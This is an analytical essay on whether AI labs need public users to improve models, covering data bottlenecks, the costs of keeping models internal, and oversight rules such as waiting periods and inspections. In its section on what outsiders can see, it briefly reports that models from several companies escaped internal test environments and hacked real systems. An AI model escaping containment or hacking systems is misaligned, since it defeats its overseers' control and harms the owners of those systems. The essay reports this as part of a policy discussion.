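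Patel also expected that a thousand agents working as consultants would learn a great deal, but that the next thousand would learn less. Suppose a problem comes up in one consulting job out of a thousand. If each agent does one job, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 agents meets the problem, and a 95% chance that at least one of the first 3,000 does. Beyond that, more agents mostly help with rarer problems. Learning this way therefore needs real jobs, but perhaps not very many of each kind.

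Some lessons may not be worth pooling. Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of such small tasks, so nobody would build a training programme for each. An agent would have to learn them on the job, and much of what it learned would be useless in another laboratory.

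Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives broader reasons why companies can't skip deployment. Customers' payments fund training, and their use produces data and shows a developer what the current models can and can't do. The essay also distinguishes faster progress in models from faster change in the economy. Most of the obstacles it lists, such as court cases, regulation and old computer systems, slow change in the economy. Technologik expects models to keep getting better at an increasing pace, so the essay only partly supports Reed's claim that the models themselves would stop improving at most things.

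### Build the learner first

Davidson accepts that an AI can't do thousands of jobs without data about them, but he disagrees about when it needs the data and how much. He divides the future into three phases and looks for three kinds of shortage in each. A company may have too little data of a kind it already has (quantity), data that shows a skill done too badly (quality), or no data on some skill (coverage).

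| Phase | Main shortage | Effect Davidson expects |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Coverage of research skills such as judging which ideas are promising | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Quality above the level of human experts, and coverage of newly invented methods | Some slowing, probably less than a doubling of its length |
| Broad deployment | Coverage of thousands of particular jobs | Most work in competitive industries automated within a year |

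Davidson's argument rests mainly on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, but people have also used that ability to do string theory. He therefore thinks a company could first develop a better learning algorithm inside its data centre, on tasks a computer can set and mark. It would then gather data on other jobs, and would need much less of it.

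The learner would have to be very different from today's. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn from less data, but not by enough. A common formula for a model's prediction error L is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants measured in experiments. Making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term. According to Patel, that would let a well-balanced model reach the same error with about a tenth of the data, and people are thousands to millions of times more efficient.

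Davidson lists other ways AI might learn as efficiently as humans. Researchers might improve training algorithms directly. Models already learn quickly from examples within a single conversation, and researchers could extend this so that a model builds up new ideas over months of work. A model might also get more out of a little real data by generating practice material from it. If all of these failed, the automated researchers could search for an entirely new method. Davidson isn't sure that better training algorithms alone would reach human efficiency, but he expects some combination of methods to match or beat it, and his best evidence that such efficiency is possible is that people already have it.

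He then estimates how long the data would take to gather. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which he says would give the AI 300 years of experience. The total is closer to 333 years (1,000 × 4 / 12). These are calendar years with ordinary working weeks, so they equal about eight forty-year careers.

For 1,000 different jobs, the company would need a million volunteers. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company that expects to automate most of the economy could afford this, if 333 years of work is enough. Reed's guess for coding without the internet was at least five million years of work, 15,000 times as much. The figures differ so much because Reed is describing today's learners, while Davidson is describing the learner he expects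 the explosion to produce.

Recordings also show only what a skilled worker did, not what would have happened if the AI had done something else. An AI could watch 1,000 salespeople for four months and still not know how customers react to the mistakes that only an AI makes. Davidson allows for slower learning in jobs that depend on one particular role, where the AI would have to shadow the person who does it. Even so, the AI would probably need some practice on the job after watching.

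### Can a lab judge a learner without real jobs?

Reed anticipated the idea of building the learner first. He points out that evolution had a diverse set of real problems to work with, and he doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without one.

Davidson proposes that researchers develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns very different things, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or a badly designed government computer system. They would also try it on a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it learned all of them quickly. Human learning did not evolve for office work, whereas a company could develop an algorithm for that purpose and measure its progress. Patel suggests similar tests, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether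 one trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

Davidson's argument is stronger, because a company doesn't need data on every job to test a new learning algorithm. It could choose jobs for which it already has many records, such as the financial models that former bankers built for OpenAI, and count how many examples the algorithm needs to reach a given standard. If the number fell from thousands to ten across many jobs, the algorithm would probably do well on other jobs too.

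Davidson's examples of transfer don't fully support his argument, though. AlphaZero's algorithm could master both chess and Go because both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, but it can't learn to negotiate a contract. The Transformer did spread to robot control, but it still needs an enormous amount of data there. Patel says companies have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations and still can't get robots to do complex, open-ended work, though a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours.

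The test also requires somebody to judge the results. A program can check whether an AI has won a game, but success at editing Patel's videos, his example of a job that GPT-6 can't do, depends partly on what he and his audience like. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Patel's essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks current AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work, especially after they have been trained to score well on that judgment. In one small example, Kongsilp's shopping model got worse when it learned from its own verdicts. A company could pay people to judge the results, as long as the AI doesn't need their opinion too often.

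The two sides also read the history of AI differently. Reed notes that most efficiency gains seem to have come from better data and few from better algorithms, which he takes as a bad sign for anyone hoping to invent a better learner. Patel paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which also found that data explained more of the progress. But the data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Neither task required customers or experts in other fields. This applies to the general text that models learn from first, not to the expert examples that later teach them particular skills.

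### How much slower?

Even if a company can build its learner without users, missing data could slow it down, a problem Davidson describes as a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such material will exist for a replacement that an AI has just invented. A model that learns slowly won't master the new design from a few AI-written papers, so it may be worse at using its own invention than at using the Transformer. The company can generate practice material, but that takes time and computing power, and data better than any human expert could supply would be harder to make.

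Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. That is a judgment and not the result of a calculation, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose the first big advance takes four months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. However many follow, the total stays below

4 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 13.3 months.

If missing data makes every advance take 50% longer, the limit rises to 20 months and progress still accelerates, as Davidson says. But the slowdown might grow with each advance. If the first advance takes 20% longer, the second 44% longer and so on, with the slowdown factor multiplied by 1.2 each time, the limit is 4.8 / (1 − 0.84) = 30 months, more than double the limit without missing data. If the factor is multiplied by 1.5 each time, every advance takes slightly longer than the last and the explosion never happens.

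So his estimate holds only if the handicap stays about the same. He argues that it will, because every new design arrives without a body of human writing. He also argues that the paradigm tax disappears once models can learn from a few papers. Reed is less hopeful. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that even very good automated researchers probably won't be as good at inventing new paradigms. He also imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera and narrating their work. The company would first need months of recordings, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could add several years.

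Nathan Lambert expects friction to grow for a different reason. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI will help to build AI, but that more and more of the effort will be wasted. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without harming the model's existing abilities. A model that scores better also isn't always one that people find more productive. Thousands of similar agents will tend to try the same things, too. Lambert therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive.

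Lambert's point about productivity is the one relevant to users. A company that watched only its test scores could spend months on improvements that nobody would notice. In AI research, however, the people who would notice work at the company. His argument therefore supports keeping human researchers involved, but it supports having outside users only for skills that those researchers can't judge.

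Davidson concedes more about the start of automation, when a company may have to build practice material for most parts of AI research. Researchers have published plenty of code but few records of how they decide what to try, and practising one skill still doesn't make models much better at others. Building the material can be slow even for a company with money. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that one of its projects needs experts in attacking AI systems, and that only a limited number are available to hire.

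This shortage hasn't stopped progress so far. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. Patel used to think it implausible that automated researchers could solve a learning problem they had themselves. He now expects AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change improves training, which it can measure, and that AI progressed rapidly in mathematics on questions of that kind.

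### Who owns the records of work?

After the explosion, Davidson's company would still have to persuade other firms to let it record their staff. Davidson takes seriously that they would likely refuse. Many firms stay ahead of their rivals because of what only they know, and if they share it, the AI company can sell the resulting skill to everyone. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

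His first answer is that the AI company could offer a high enough price. If a firm expects $1 billion in future profits and an AI company could earn $5 billion from the firm's records, any price in between leaves both better off. The payment could include shares in the AI company. But owners may prefer to keep running their business, or hold out for a larger share of the gains.

Davidson puts more weight on private deals, in which the AI learns from a firm's records and works only for that firm. This lets the firm keep its advantage. Once one company in a competitive industry has such an AI, the others will find it hard to do without one. Staff may still resist training their replacement, and managers may not trust the AI company to keep its word.

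Private deals would also prevent the pooling that Patel's version of the explosion relies on. A firm with ten people in a given job would need 33 years to record 333 years of experience. But if the AI learned as efficiently as a person who needed a year to learn the job, those ten people could record enough in about five weeks. If the AI learned efficiently enough, refusals by other firms would matter much less to the AI company, which would otherwise depend on all of them.

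Reed draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. He thinks firms and governments that hold records of real work have far more power than they realise and should use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. He singles out Europe, which he thinks is unlikely to build a superintelligence but has a long history of science and industry to draw on. An AI company that couldn't get the data might buy or start businesses and take over one industry after another. It would then have the records without asking anybody, but would also have to run the businesses.

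Davidson's forecast that AI will learn most work within a year covers only competitive industries. A public hospital or a tax office has no competitors to pressure it to adopt AI.

### Before deployment or after?

On both views, an AI that had automated its own research would at first still be poor at most other work. Davidson predicts that AI will gain a general ability to learn before it is widely deployed, and will then learn particular jobs within months from recordings and limited trials. Reed predicts that AI will become skilled in one field at a time, after companies have used it in that field for some time.

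Patel has moved towards Davidson's view, and expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Others still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Those forecasts also depend on computing power and on how quickly ideas run out, so they don't measure how much either forecaster thinks AI needs users to improve.

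A more direct sign would be the number of people it takes to teach a model one more skill. By Patel's account, that number was still in the hundreds in mid-2026, and he wasn't sure that models had become much more efficient learners in recent years. If Davidson is right, it should fall sharply once AI does most of the research, even for jobs that no customer has yet given the model. The company will still have to hire hundreds of people for each new skill if Reed is right, even as its test scores keep rising.

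## What does a lab lose by keeping its best model from the public?

Even if automated research doesn't stall without users, waiting for them could slow it down. Suppose a lab takes ten weeks to improve its model once, with eight weeks of research and two of waiting to see how users respond. If AI makes the research k times faster and the wait lasts w weeks, the lab gets through its rounds faster by a factor of

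10 / (8/k + w).

| Change | Research (weeks) | Wait (weeks) | Whole round (weeks) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation removes three quarters of the wait | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Research becomes ten times faster | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

Without simulation, the two-week wait would remain even if research were instant, so the lab could never speed up by more than a factor of five. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why simulated users may become more valuable as research speeds up. They save the lab very little time while research is slow, but more than double its speed once research is fast.

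Waiting for users limits speed only if every round needs fresh evidence from them. A lab that consulted users after every fifth round would finish five rounds in 6 weeks instead of 14. The lab doesn't need to wait for users when it tests a new training method, because it can measure the effect itself.

### What sets the length of the wait

A company has to wait for each user to react, and then for enough users to react. Having more users shortens only the second delay. Cursor can finish a round in about five hours because Composer has many users and they react quickly. If an agent works unattended overnight, its user can't judge the result before morning. A company that wants to know whether a new version makes customers renew their annual subscriptions may have to wait a year, however many customers it has.

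Companies can look at earlier signs instead, such as whether customers come back the following week, but these are often less reliable. For example, ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings arrived within seconds but favoured flattering answers.

In the example, if longer tasks doubled the wait to four weeks, research that was ten times faster would speed up each round by a factor of only 2.1.

### The millionth user

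A lab with a small trial may lose less than one would expect from the number of missing users. In December 2025, Patel guessed that the diminishing returns he expected from deploying more copies of a model might follow a power law. If a model's errors fell in proportion to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of copies and the exponent is again invented, they would halve between one copy and a thousand, and halve again by a million. The first thousand copies would therefore provide two thirds of the improvement that a million would. Those thousand would need varied work, though, because a wider variety of users helped in Jin and colleagues' study.

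Patel also thought that user data had done little to keep any company ahead. Rivals kept catching up, perhaps by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours or working out how a product was made. Anthropic's own history fits this. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished its first Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Yet by some measures Claude 3 was the most capable model available to the public when it came out in March 2024. OpenAI's early users were worth a lot of money but didn't give it a lasting technical lead. (Anthropic had customers of its own by then, so the comparison doesn't cover a lab that never gets any.)

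### Four months with Mythos

By August 2026, Patel was making a case for early release in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He argues that if models keep learning from their work after release, the best one would attract more users with harder and more useful work, learn from their feedback, and get further ahead. His example is Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models, which Anthropic used internally from February but released to the public only in June. With continual learning, a lab that waited that long would give up four months of experience, and a rival with a weaker model could use those months to improve. Patel expects labs to subsidise customers who let models learn from their sessions, and perhaps to deny their best models to companies that refuse.

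Returns diminish when every copy of a model does the same work, so the millionth copy adds little. But people give a much better model work that they never gave its predecessor, and nobody has yet seen the first thousand sessions of that work. A lab would therefore lose the most by withholding a model well ahead of everything on the market, which is also the kind it is most likely to hold back.

But so far, models learn very little while in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that as of early 2026, developers froze leading models' weights on release. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change those weights, and a chatbot that seems to remember someone is reading stored notes. The main obstacle to updating weights after release is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a model already knew.

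Developers can reduce the forgetting by mixing old material with new, or by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of extra ones. The extra weights work for small changes but not for learning a very different skill. Google's Nested Learning design updates some layers quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just makes the model forget a little less. Google had tried it only on small models.

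Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that somebody would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026, but in August Patel was still writing about it as something to come. Cursor comes closest, since it retrains its Composer model several times a day, but it does so in batches and for one kind of work.

So Anthropic probably lost much less learning in the four months than Patel's argument implies, but it did lose some of its lead over competitors. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering a critic of Anthropic's safety record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. He said the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*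 suggests that a shortage of computing power also influenced the decision. If so, Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway, and caution cost it less than four months of sales.

Anthropic still had some outside users for Mythos. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that in April the company gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. These partners were working on cyber defence, so Anthropic could learn from them how Mythos handled real systems that its own staff don't run, but not what a schoolteacher or a small shop would do with the model.

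The June release gave Anthropic only part of what it had been missing. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the public model, Fable 5, as a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards. When a request seems to involve hacking, dangerous biology or building leading AI models, a weaker model answers instead. This happens with roughly 5% of ordinary requests. Anthropic therefore learns little from the public about how its best model performs in those fields, however many people use Fable 5.

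### Three companies' plans

OpenAI has mostly released its models in steps, a practice AI companies call "iterative deployment". The usual reasoning, as Patel has put it, is that people can get used to weaker systems and prepare for stronger ones. Littlejohn, in *Society Is Not Software*, describes the practice as releasing a model, seeing what works and applying the lessons to the next one. He thinks this suits ordinary applications, but that with AI all of society becomes the laboratory. His objection is about who bears the risk, so it would hold even if the method produced better models.

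On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI also says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A pause like that sets a lab back more than a delayed release does, because the lab's own research has to wait too.

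Safe Superintelligence, a company run by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, planned a "straight shot", building superintelligence before selling anything. When Patel asked in November 2025 if this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He liked avoiding the "rat race" of the market and the compromises that come with it. He also thought having no product saved money. His company had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but they spend much of their money on running models for customers, sales staff and research into product features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. On those figures, having no customers narrows the gap in research money but still leaves a large one.

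Sutskever changed the plan because powerful AI might take a long time to arrive, and because he had come to think that people can't imagine it until they see it. He compared reading about it to talking about old age while young. These reasons had little to do with improving the model. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

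Sutskever said he would release the system gradually even after a straight shot. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. So his company would still have users, but later. Davidson describes a similar order of events in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which the learner comes first and the jobs come afterwards.

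Anthropic sells its models but has started to hold some back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

The same essay describes a separate delay, in which Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

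Outsiders have reason to doubt that the loss was large. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's account, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also notes that Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier.

### What a lab's own staff can replace

Anthropic's staff used Mythos while the public waited for it, and they could probably supply most of the feedback useful for AI research. A lab that wants to automate its research may therefore lose more by keeping a model from its staff than by keeping it from the public. Anthropic has begun to accept some of that loss. Amodei wrote that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier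 model for research on more capable ones, except for safety work.

The effect of internal use on research speed has changed quickly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying it could confidently credit the gains behind Mythos to human research. The company had interviewed the people involved, who had only earlier, weaker models to help them. By the autumn, METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Neither finding suggests that a lack of public users held researchers up.

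The lab's staff are less likely to notice what is wrong with its product. The Tech Trenches post describes going back to an older Claude model during the period that METR studied, because the new one had stopped following instructions. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding tool, and kept it there for about a month. An AI director at the chipmaker AMD examined 6,852 sessions and found that the typical length of visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600.

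Customers use the product as the company ships it, whereas researchers may use other settings or an unreleased model. One customer's complaint doesn't show how common a problem is, and a lower setting doesn't mean that the underlying model is worse. A lab could catch this particular fault by making some employees use the public version, but it would have more trouble finding faults that appear only in other people's projects.

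### What outsiders can see

If models need users to improve, every lab has to release its models regularly, so governments can track progress by watching releases. They can also test a model at release and stop it. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei proposes that a release that fails high safety standards be "blocked or reversed".

If models don't need users to improve, such a rule may apply too late. In the example at the start of this section, a lab with automated research would complete about six rounds in the four months that Mythos stayed private if each round included two weeks of waiting for users. Without the wait, it would complete more than twenty. A government that tested only released models would test only the model from the last round. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, objected to Amodei's proposal in June, arguing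 that development needs restricting rather than deployment.

Models can also do harm before release. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. An introduction to Littlejohn's essay quotes an Axios report that many employees of AI companies no longer believe their unreleased models can be safely released. If the employees are right, labs may keep their best models internal for longer, and rules about release will cover fewer of the labs' models.

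Amodei's November proposals would cover more of a company's internal use of its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he wants companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's idea of a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one.

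A waiting period like this would restore the delay that a lab avoids by not relying on users. With 0.8 weeks of research and 60 to 90 days of waiting, a round would take 9 to 14 weeks, about as long as before the lab automated anything. The actual effect would be weaker, because researchers could keep working with their older models while they waited.

Checking such rules is harder than checking a release. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to log which jobs use a new model during the 14 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports risk reports but suspects a reluctant company could game them without much difficulty, and he thinks evaluators haven't received the full access that labs promised. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*,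 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to receive reports on how much AI research has been automated. This proposal is better suited to progress without users, because the figures could show that a lab was speeding up even if it released nothing.

Continual learning would complicate release rules even if users turned out to be essential. Patel points out that a model updated every day from millions of work sessions has no distinct point where training ends and deployment starts. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Patel concludes that governments shouldn't finalize their rules yet, and that if they want to evaluate models, they should inspect companies monthly or quarterly.

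Regular inspections would work for a model kept inside the lab as well as for one that learns from its customers, so a government could start them before settling whether AI systems need real users to improve. Inspectors couldn't examine every version, though. If Cursor produces a new version of Composer every five hours, a monthly inspection would cover about one version in 144, and the inspectors would have to judge how Cursor trains and tests the rest.
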